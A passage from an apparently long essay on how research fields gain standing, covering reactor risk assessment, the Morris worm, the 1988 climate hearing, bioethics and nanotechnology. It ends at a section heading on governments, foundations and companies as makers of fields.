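|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

With the defect, the two-pump plant has an accident about once in 91,000 years, eleven times as often as without it. A third pump would make the plant a hundred times safer if the pumps failed independently, but it barely helps when they share the defect.

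A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor, yet General Electric estimated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Outside experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the Reactor Safety Study, which grew to almost 60 experts. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Some commissioners cared more about public relations. James Ramey, the most influential of them, said he was against the study if it showed "just one human life" lost. The commission fully approved the study only in May 1973, after Rasmussen produced a rough estimate of one serious accident in a million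 years.

The 1974 draft of Rasmussen's study put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 for each year a reactor ran. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. But the published summary, which Ramey had helped to shape, compared reactors with everyday dangers. According to *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the main finding was that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a meteorite disaster. Statisticians can estimate the risk of a plane crash from many past crashes, but Rasmussen's figures for reactors were highly uncertain.

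In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that he had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group found the report's peer review inadequate and its summary a poor guide to its contents, but judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety work, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

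Lewis's distinction between the method and the number allowed regulators to return to the method after the accident at Three Mile Island that March, which began with the kind of small fault the study had emphasized. In 1988 the NRC asked operators to search every plant for weak points, and most used probabilistic risk assessment. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using the method wherever the data allowed. A reviewer of the book on the subject by Wellock, the NRC's historian, still considers it an open question whether this was the best approach.

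The engineers had advantages that Sagan's group lacked. Regulators regularly have to decide which valve or backup generator deserves attention, and a rough ranking of risks helps them even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. Each year of reactor operation also supplies new failure data. No government had a routine use for a better estimate of nuclear winter, and nobody can safely test such an estimate.

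### What the calculations left out

Military planners also favoured what they could calculate. For more than half a century, the US government left fire out of its predictions of the damage from its own nuclear weapons, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. Eden, a Stanford researcher, found that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage and cover four to 25 times the area. Because planners underestimated what each warhead would destroy, the government built far more warheads than its own plans needed.

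Eden's *Whole World on Fire* traces planners' omission of fire damage to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers wanted to know whether a bomb would knock down a particular building, so they paid for research on blast and became very good at predicting it. A letter in *Physics Today*, published under the title "Book Review on Fire", adds that some of the Americans who surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed that fire damage made blast damage hard to measure. Planners nearly included fire damage in the early 1990s.

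In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review in Physics Today, Peter Zimmerman objected that specialists had long known about fire and that Eden had mistaken this for a conspiracy. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that he had misreported her examples. Zimmerman could be right about the specialists without refuting her, because her subject is what the organisation put into its plans. Planners had a respectable reason to be cautious about fire, since it depends on the weather and they wanted damage they could count on. That justifies treating fire damage as uncertain, but setting it at zero kept the work on the part of the problem that was easiest to solve. This is a clear case of problem drift, and it probably also hurt nuclear winter research, where the behaviour of burning cities is still one of the least certain steps.

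The reactor analysts on Rasmussen's team left out sabotage because nobody could give it a meaningful probability. Failure rates for parts such as pumps don't capture the risk, because a saboteur can read the fault tree and choose the combination of parts whose failure defeats every backup. In 1972 the Air Force's panel on computer security had criticised computer manufacturers for much the same omission.

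Organisational failure is harder to represent in a fault tree. The study counted operators' mistakes, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, but had no branch for a company that neglects maintenance or ignores warnings. Such a company makes many parts less reliable at once. If poor maintenance raises each pump's chance of failure from one in 100 to three in 100, the chance that both fail rises ninefold, even without a shared defect. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators. An analyst could have included a flood in the fault tree, but it would have been much harder to include the owner's decision, three years earlier, not to act on its own calculation that a wave that high was possible.

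## Comparisons of many fields, including some that failed

Computer security, algorithmic fairness, climate science and nuclear-risk science all survived, so we can't tell from their histories whether fields that failed had the same advantages. Two projects compared many fields, including a few that never won much acceptance. Both projects came from people with ties to effective altruism, which influenced the cases they chose.

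### Ten technology fields

Snodin and his colleague Megan Kinniment studied how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, meaning able to attract money and skilled people without relying on a small group of people or funders. They looked for regular funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and broad agreement among researchers about the main problems. Being self-sustaining is close to having standing, although a field could be self-sustaining without the respect of neighbouring fields.

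Quantum computing shows how Snodin and Kinniment applied the definition. In 1993 a few theorists were working on it with money meant for basic science, and the field could still have faded away. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to break widely used codes. By 1996 the US government was asking for research proposals, so Snodin and Kinniment counted the field as self-sustaining from that year.

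For each field, one researcher drew up a timeline and answered 29 yes-or-no questions about every year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. The questions included whether a prototype existed that did at least part of what the finished technology would do, whether the field was getting more than $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a real chance of failure, and whether prestigious critics or the scientific establishment had opposed it. The same researcher also judged when work on the technology began and when the field became self-sustaining.

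The project's researchers relied mostly on Wikipedia and web searches, and usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field. If they found no evidence for a factor, they often recorded a "no", which favours fields with well-documented histories. *Overview*, the project's guide, describes the choice of milestone years as the most subjective step. The researchers collected data on reusable spacecraft but left it out because most of the work in that field took place outside universities.

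Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, by Snodin and Kinniment, gives the reasons for each date.

| Field | Year | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted having reactor programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought researchers together |
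| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published two demonstrations in one issue |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several groups were active and new US funding began |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
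| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | Guests ate a prototype burger at a televised event |

These fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with a median of 18. Genetic circuits was the quickest and clean meat the slowest. Atomically precise manufacturing (building objects by controlling where each atom or molecule goes) and "engineered negligible senescence" (a programme to repair the damage that ageing causes) had not qualified, though one had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

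The eight successes took 23.5 years on average. Snodin also used a standard statistical method that accounts for unfinished cases, which raised the average to 31 years. That figure depends heavily on clean meat, because the method in effect assumes that both unfinished fields will take as long as clean meat did, 63 years.

The number of factors present predicted well whether a field was self-sustaining. Snodin suggests that a field with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors is unlikely to be self-sustaining the following year, while one with more than 20 has a good chance. He acknowledges that some of this link is automatic. A field with varied funding and many research groups will almost certainly have money and researchers, which are both on the list of factors.

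### Prototypes and pushback

All eight successful fields had early prototypes, and none faced pushback from mainstream scientists in the year it qualified. In 2020, the two unsuccessful fields had no prototypes and faced such pushback. No other factor, including funding, separated the two groups as clearly. Both unsuccessful fields had received risk-tolerant funding for at least a decade.

Hostile scientists may have held the two fields back, but they may instead have been hostile because nobody had built anything. The hostility and the lack of working technology may also both reflect how distant the goals were. Pushback tended to appear alongside other factors, perhaps because few scientists bother to attack an obscure idea. Some of the result is also unsurprising given how success was defined, because a field can seldom draw money from many sources while most scientists think it is nonsense.

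Snodin makes no causal claim. He acknowledges that he and Kinniment had trouble identifying fields that made some progress and then stalled, and that they probably knew about these two through effective altruists, rationalists and futurists, who may be especially drawn to ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists dislike. A modest research programme that nobody attacked and that ended when its grants ran out would have been a more useful comparison, but it would have been harder to find because Wikipedia would have less about it.

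Using one coder per field also risked bias, because a person who had just recorded several factors appearing in 2005 might have been tempted to choose 2005 as the year of success. Snodin checked for this and found that the number of factors predicted success suspiciously well in the chosen year, compared with the years on either side. He thinks some of the effect could be real, because one event, such as the burger tasting, can change several things at once. The overall relationship held when he dropped three fields at random or moved the dates by a few years. But those checks can't correct a bias that affects all ten fields, and he advises readers to treat the findings as facts about these ten.

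The study also measures only whether a field survives. One reader commented that companies might fund a field generously to avoid regulation, and the field would still count as self-sustaining. The 29 factors don't include whether a field stayed focused on its original problem, so the data can't show whether any of the eight fields lost that focus.

### How outsiders took over medical ethics

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) while working for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how to help young fields grow. He chose cases partly because good sources existed and partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. He concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often worked. Some of his leads came from collections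 of philanthropic case studies, which probably contain more successes than failures.

He studied bioethics most thoroughly. For much of the twentieth century, Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics, which in practice usually meant doing one's best for the patient. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) left each doctor to interpret its principles for himself. After heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, people wanted answers about consent and the end of life. But most of the medical profession saw such questions as a distraction from its work.

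Theologians and philosophers took them up instead, and some made it a full-time job. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When government commissions and courts began to rule on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, these people could present themselves as experts. They influenced early laws and court decisions that still matter. This annoyed many doctors, who thought that ethical judgement in medicine required medical training.

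Teaching changed just as much. In 1972 researchers surveyed 102 American medical schools. None of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, and fifteen taught nothing on the subject. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years. Doctors had written no textbooks because there had been no market for them, so teachers used one by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two scholars with ties to the Kennedy Institute. New doctors learned to reason with the book's four principles (respect for a patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) rather than with the AMA's code.

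Hospitals followed by setting up ethics committees. A 1983 survey found them in 4.3 per cent of hospitals. A presidential commission published a model law for them, and two years later the figure had reached 60 per cent, if the two counts are comparable.

Muehlhauser takes the idea of a vacuum from Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, who tests it by looking at Europe. European hospitals had the same new machines and dilemmas, but medical societies there kept control of ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated the rules for euthanasia with legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major role. British doctors kept older patients off dialysis without a public debate. New technology alone therefore can't explain why bioethics became powerful in America. Baker's comparison is good evidence for the vacuum, although Europe and America also differed in their courts and in who paid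 for medical care.

Muehlhauser warns that his summary is a gross oversimplification and might be substantially wrong. If it is broadly right, bioethicists benefited because an established profession did not defend its own territory, something no newcomer can arrange. Early machine-learning researchers left a similar but smaller opening when they treated fairness as a matter for lawyers.

His account of conservative American lawyers, drawn mainly from a history by Steven Teles, compares failure and success within one movement. In the 1970s conservatives set up public-interest law firms region by region. This tied the firms to local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a government programme favoured their own companies. In a 1980 report for a conservative foundation, Michael Horowitz criticised nearly all of this work and urged conservatives to compete for law students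 instead. Firms founded on similar lines around 1990 won important Supreme Court cases, which the older firms had not done, though the court had also become more conservative by then.

Henry Manne, a law professor, ran seminars that taught economics to other law professors and to judges, and this part of the movement had needed no correction. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. The seminars provided the sustained contact with recruits that Frickel and Gross consider important. Teles thinks people came because the seminars were intellectually exciting.

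### Cryonics and its neighbours

Two of Muehlhauser's fields grew very slowly. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people whom doctors can no longer save, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of tiny machines that bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything. Eric Drexler popularised it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Snodin coded much the same field under the name atomically precise manufacturing, so the two projects do not offer independent evidence about it.

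Advocates of both ideas wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they won a lot of media coverage. They also alienated the scientists they most needed to recruit, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other, by speaking dismissively of them. Those scientists also resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly believed it was getting a lot of money too.

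Cryobiologists were unusually aggressive in separating their field from cryonics. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels. They also asked California's funeral regulator to investigate and close cryonics organisations. This account comes from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser notes that he may be biased.

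The simplest explanation for the slow growth is that the ideas may not work. Muehlhauser accepts that this could explain all of it, and says he is very uncertain whether the publicity and insults made any difference. Nuclear winter research expanded at first despite publicity, but Sagan, unlike these advocates, was already a respected scientist with calculations to publish.

### What happened to the nanotechnology fears

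Drexler feared that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, turning it into "grey goo". Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* cites an estimate that this would take three or four hours. Few people outside the field thought about this risk until 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* that society might have to give up some technologies, perhaps including nanotechnology.

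The US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative the same year. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes the initiative as a way to coordinate research across federal agencies. Officials defined nanotechnology as work on structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres, which included much of chemistry and materials science. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil, two officials from the Clinton White House, traced the concept to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman and to microscopes built at IBM. In *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler complained that the broad definition let specialists attach Feynman's glamour to unrelated research. He also thought the resulting coalition feared that public concern about the dangers would threaten its funding.

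An earlier version of a 2003 nanotechnology bill in Congress called for a study of whether Drexler's idea, molecular manufacturing, was feasible. The final version asked only about "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. According to The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, an official of the industry's trade group admitted to a reporter that the group had asked a senator's staff to remove the original study. The group's president ridiculed the accusation.

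That December, Drexler debated the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley in a trade magazine. Smalley ended by accusing him of having "scared our children". *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the exchange as part of a political struggle over whose research counted as nanotechnology, with funding at stake.

The National Research Council eventually called for experiments. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed its recommendation of "proof-of-principle studies", but The New Atlantis later reported that federal agencies had funded none of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* doubted that a lack of money was the real obstacle. Some official interest returned in August 2015, when the Department of Energy held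 a workshop on the subject. In his keynote, Drexler (2015) listed building blocks that included engineered proteins and DNA structures, both from neighbouring fields that had prospered. Snodin had dated the success of DNA nanotechnology to 2001, partly because the government's initiative had begun by then.

Research on the dangers also shifted, from grey goo to the effects of very small particles on health and the environment, according to Rip and van Amerom's *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*. This shift may have been a correction. The New Statesman called the toxicity of such particles perhaps the only sound scientific concern anyone had raised, and Drexler himself had stopped emphasizing grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he explained that factories could build with molecules more simply without self-copying machines, and that talk of runaway replicators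 had distracted people from serious issues such as competition between states.

So the move away from grey goo was reasonable, and particles in sunscreen were a real and immediate subject for research. The rewritten study is better evidence of problem drift than that move. All of Drexler's other warnings depended on whether anyone could build his machines, and Congress replaced that question with one that suited the industry and already had an answer. The word "nanotechnology" gained standing but brought very little to the programme it had first described. Open Philanthropy found a few small non-profit organisations working on atomically precise manufacturing and little explicit attention from universities. The idea still has supporters, and the Nanofactory Collaboration reports that one possible route to a working molecular factory was published in 2025.

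### Does a field need a prestigious advocate?

Most of the fields that Snodin and Kinniment count as successful had no prestigious advocate in the year they qualified, so Snodin concludes that a field does not need one. Frickel and Gross, by contrast, give high-status figures a leading role.

The two claims concern different stages. Frickel and Gross's claim is about how a movement emerges, while Snodin and Kinniment start from a point when research is already under way and look at what was present once it could sustain itself. Snodin also points out that something can help a great deal without being necessary. Snodin and Kinniment think Feynman's support probably helped quantum computing in the 1980s, but eight successes and two failures are too few to show how much such support helps.

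Their categories may also hide some of the effect. They recorded separately whether powerful people wanted the technology, and in six of the eight successful fields, powerful people first wanted it between the start of research and the year of success. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, paid for the burger event. He had money and fame but no standing among tissue engineers, whereas Frickel and Gross mean senior scholars who can provide both jobs and respectability.

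Differences between the samples probably explain much of the rest. Frickel and Gross study movements that, by definition, meet resistance. None of the eight successful technology fields faced mainstream pushback when it qualified, so some may never have been movements in this sense. A technology field can also win over people who have never heard of its founder. Ned Seeman worked on DNA nanotechnology for about twenty years, largely alone at first, until his results and better tools drew in other groups. Two scientists spent about a decade on the side effects that had made RNA vaccines look like a dead end.

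Bioethics is a harder test because it had no device to demonstrate. Baker calls its founders an "oddball collection" of marginal intellectuals, so a field outside technology can apparently also succeed without stars. But according to a history Muehlhauser cites, scientists at conferences in the early 1960s were already voicing worries about the new medicine. High-status people raised the complaint, and outsiders then built the field. This fits both Frickel and Gross's proposition about how movements emerge and Snodin's finding that a field can become established without a famous champion.

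None of the ten technology fields was founded to study a danger. In computer security, a tiger team's successful break-in could convince doubters much as a prototype does. Charney's panel had no such demonstration and relied more on its members' reputations.

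## Events that moved concerns up the agenda

A tiger team can show that a computer is insecure by breaking into it, but nobody can responsibly cause a reactor meltdown or warm the planet to show that the danger is real. People who study such dangers often have to wait for an accident to convince others. Political scientists call this kind of accident a focusing event because it suddenly draws official and public attention to a problem. In histories of these fields, such events get a lot of credit, including some for changes that were already coming.

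### Kingdon's window

The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* to learn why officials take up some problems and ignore others. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his answer as three separate streams. In the first, people call attention to problems. In the second, specialists develop remedies, sometimes for years before anyone asks for one. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when a problem, a workable remedy and a favourable political moment come together. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity, and most such windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) emphasize that the remedy may have to exist beforehand, because attention often moves on before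 anyone can design one.

Kingdon counted disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) for counting only disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear, and he has usually looked for them over the following two years. He thinks such events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but don't create new policies by themselves.

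Judging events by their effects makes it easy to overstate their influence. A fair test is to compare what existed before and after the event, and then ask how much of the change was already under way. For example, the fairness workshop was already running when ProPublica published its report on COMPAS, and the AI safety field had organisations and donors before the chatbots released since late 2022.

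### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the Internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the worm exploited a debugging feature in a mail program and a flaw in a program for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and moved easily between machines set up to trust one another. The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had reached thousands of computers. It destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself until the machines slowed down or stopped. By the evening of 4 November, experts, mostly at universities, had removed it from most sites.

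Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, which, according to GAO, reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10 per cent of MIT's computers were infected and applying it to the whole network. But the worm could infect only two kinds of computer, and other sites had different proportions of them. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Even the lower count included machines at most of the leading American research centres.

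During the attack, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but made it harder to get the fixes. Two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours coordinating work at Berkeley and MIT, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). One of them, Bill Scherlis, then sent the head of the agency a memo proposing a permanent team. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to put the team there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December.

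DARPA could act within weeks because the remedy was small. CERT began with five people at its centre and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could not make anyone follow its advice. It needed no new law, and DARPA already funded the institute that housed it. The researchers at Berkeley and MIT had also just shown that such a team could work. Seven months after the worm, GAO was still only recommending a stronger body that would set security policy for the whole Internet.

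Some official concern came before the worm. A congressman requested GAO's report on 14 October 1988, although he and the auditors agreed on its exact scope later. There is no sign of a plan for a response team before November, however, so the worm was probably the main reason for CERT's creation. By 2015 there were 316 response teams in 69 countries.

The worm's effect on research is harder to date. Eugene Spafford, whose advisers had seen "no future" in applied security research, told Computerwoche that the worm suddenly changed many people's minds. In CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), he described a slower change, writing that it took further attacks to convince people. Until the late 1990s, many still thought security meant careful housekeeping and was not a proper field of study. He heard that this objection came up when Purdue considered him for tenure. The slower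 account fits the dates better, since Purdue did not set up the first degree programme in the subject until 2000.

The symposium on security and privacy changed sooner. Neumann and colleagues call its 1989 meeting, the first after the worm, the "Year of the Virus". Two MIT researchers presented a detailed analysis of the worm, and the programme had four papers and a panel on intrusion detection and virus-related flaws. Formal proofs may have begun to lose their dominance that year. But the symposium had already covered viruses and intrusion detection in 1988, before the worm, and an early paper on detecting intruders dates from 1981.

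The worm therefore strengthened one side of an existing argument. It got in through ordinary programs and never attacked the core of the operating system, the part that researchers had worked hardest to prove secure.

### The summer of 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Hansen (1988) reported in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average. He put the probability of that much warming happening by chance at about 1 per cent, so he said with 99 per cent confidence that the trend was real. The 99 per cent applied only to the trend. He concluded that people had caused the warming because the measurements were similar to what models predicted from the greenhouse effect, and called this "a very strong case".

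Hansen also told the senators that they could not blame any specific drought on the greenhouse effect. The Associated Press (2018) opened its report, which it has since republished, with this caution. Hansen's claim was that hot summers would become more likely. By the usual definition, one summer in three in Washington had been hot, and he used his model to estimate that this would rise to between 55 and 70 per cent in the 1990s.

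The heat at the hearing was partly planned. Grist's *A climate hero* quotes an aide to Senator Tim Wirth who recalled trying to work out when Washington would be really hot. The temperature that day reached 38°C, and 15 television cameras were in the room. The hearing better fits Kingdon's idea of a symbol that catches on, which he thought mostly reinforced something people already vaguely sensed. It is not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because politicians arrange hearings in advance.

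Hansen had testified to Congress before, in 1986 and November 1987, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, an encyclopedia article. The 1987 testimony was to the same committee that heard him in June 1988, but it received little coverage. The witness and committee were the same, so comparing the two hearings, seven months apart, comes close to an experiment on the effect of hot weather on coverage. The comparison isn't perfect, because by June Hansen could also report that 1988 had so far been much warmer than 1987.

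Governments set up the IPCC later in 1988, but *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the decision back to well before that summer's drought.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, predict unprecedented warming and ask policymakers to work with them on responses |
| July 1986 | Three international bodies set up an advisory group of six experts |
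| 1986 | US agencies agree to recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science |
| May–June 1987 | The World Meteorological Organization adopts the idea, and the UN Environment Programme soon welcomes it |
| June 1988 | Hansen testifies during the drought |
| November 1988 | The IPCC meets for the first time |

The IPCC was a compromise among American agencies that disagreed about climate change. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency had described potentially catastrophic warming, while a National Research Council report had recommended waiting. The agencies were still divided when Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action. Tolba had just helped to negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. The agencies could all accept an assessment that involved governments. Bert Bolin, a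 member of the existing advisory group and later the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Allan, summarising research on climate governance, quotes the view that governments also wanted to "reassert governmental control" over the science.

The plan for the panel was therefore in place a year before the drought. Allan's summary lists the hot summer as one of several reasons for the growing will to act, along with the discovery of the ozone hole. The drought and the hearing probably drew more attention to the new panel, at least in the United States, but it would almost certainly have met without them.

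### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying cooling water stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it was shut. Other instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but on the third day the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to evacuate, and more than 100,000 people left.

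Just over two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disowned the overall risk figure in Norman Rasmussen's reactor study. But the accident combined a small leak with human error, two of the dangers the study had stressed. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny and an NRC inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin both credited the study for stressing these dangers and recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

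The accident supported the study's list of causes better than its estimate of the odds. American power reactors had by then run for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If the chance of a serious accident was one in 17,000 for each year a reactor ran, as the 1974 draft had estimated, the chance of at least one by 1979 was

1 − (1 − 1/17,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

When an event given a 3 per cent chance happens, it suggests that the estimate was too optimistic but does not refute it. Regulators could accept this and still return to the method, as Harold Lewis's review group had urged before the accident. The accident added pressure. In the early 1980s the owners of the Zion and Indian Point plants, near Chicago and New York, paid for full risk assessments to show that the plants could safely stay open. But the NRC did not ask every operator to search for weak points until nine years after the accident.

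Birkland considers Three Mile Island a fairly weak focusing event. According to the bookseller Woodslane's summary of his book *After Disaster*, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills. Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were less tangible and politicians were already divided over nuclear power. This is compatible with the revival of risk assessment, because the NRC could return to an existing method on its own authority, whereas a new law needed agreement among opponents in Congress. Reactor orders had almost stopped by 1978, the year before the accident, so the accident did not start their decline.

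### The fire at Browns Ferry

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama four years earlier had a much smaller effect. On 22 March 1975, a worker used a candle to look for draughts where cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One of the two running reactors lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep its core covered with water.

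The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant was a clear demonstration of a shared failure. The plant had several backup systems, but their cables ran close together, so one fire could disable them all. Rasmussen's team, which was then finishing its report on reactor safety, added a short analysis estimating that such fires would increase the chance of a meltdown by only about a fifth. The NRC issued guidance on fire protection in 1976 but did not adopt binding rules for existing plants until November 1980, twenty months after Three Mile Island. Some utilities then challenged the rules in court.

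The response was probably weaker partly because the public was never in obvious danger. No radiation escaped, nobody had to leave home, and the fire was out before most Americans heard of it. At Three Mile Island the uncertainty lasted for days, with reporters on the spot, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The remedy was also expensive, because it meant separating cables in finished plants. And in 1975 Rasmussen's method still had official support, so it didn't need an accident to restore its standing.

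An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent power, and someone closed a second valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be far more serious at full power, but his warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The technical lesson was almost the same in both cases, so the damage and public alarm at Three Mile Island probably explain most of the difference in response.

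### When attention moves on

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem usually rises and fades, in an essay that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first experts worry about the problem while the public hardly notices. Then people discover it and become alarmed, but are very confident that it can be solved quickly. They gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and take away something that many of them enjoy. Some become discouraged, some stop thinking about it and others get bored, and a newer problem takes its place. Birkland adds that people who oppose change have a reason to slow the debate down, so that the public starts discussing costs before anyone has acted.

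Downs thought the attention did some good, because the organisations people set up during an alarm almost always survive it, so the problem gets more attention on average than it did before. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. It found that activity in five policy areas averaged 66 per cent more after its busiest decade than before it.

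That figure is probably too high, because the "1930s" in their data lasted less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve, which makes later activity look greater. Activity per year still rose in defence, foreign affairs and welfare, but it fell in transport and housing. Housing is not among the five areas, although it peaked in the 1940s. So surviving organisations are common, but a lasting rise in activity is less certain.

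CERT fits Downs's description well. It outlasted the news about the worm, and its work was broader than the event that led to its creation. DARPA (1988) cited the recent worm as an example of the threats CERT would handle, but also asked the team to help find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them. The team's first emergency call, on the night CERT was announced, was about an intruder in a federal laboratory.

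Other people worked to prevent a repeat. Within two days of the worm's release, Berkeley researchers had published fixes for the two flaws it exploited. In the following weeks, intruders broke into computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a flaw in a third program, used to transfer files. Berkeley had sent out a fix for that flaw in October, before the worm. Mitre had installed the fix on many of its machines but not on the one the intruders found, and a supplier of some of Livermore's computers had not yet provided it. Fixing the flaws the worm used was much easier than getting hundreds of sites to install every fix promptly, because part-time system managers had little reason to do so once the alarm was over.

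Probabilistic risk assessment can help with this problem because a fault tree can include accidents that have never happened, but only if analysts think of them. Rasmussen's team considered a fire like the one at Browns Ferry only after that fire had happened. Interest in the accidents the team had predicted returned only after an accident similar to one of them occurred.

Attacks on computers have continued to exploit flaws that already had fixes. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread around the world in minutes through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many computers still didn't have it.

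## Governments, foundations and companies as makers of fields

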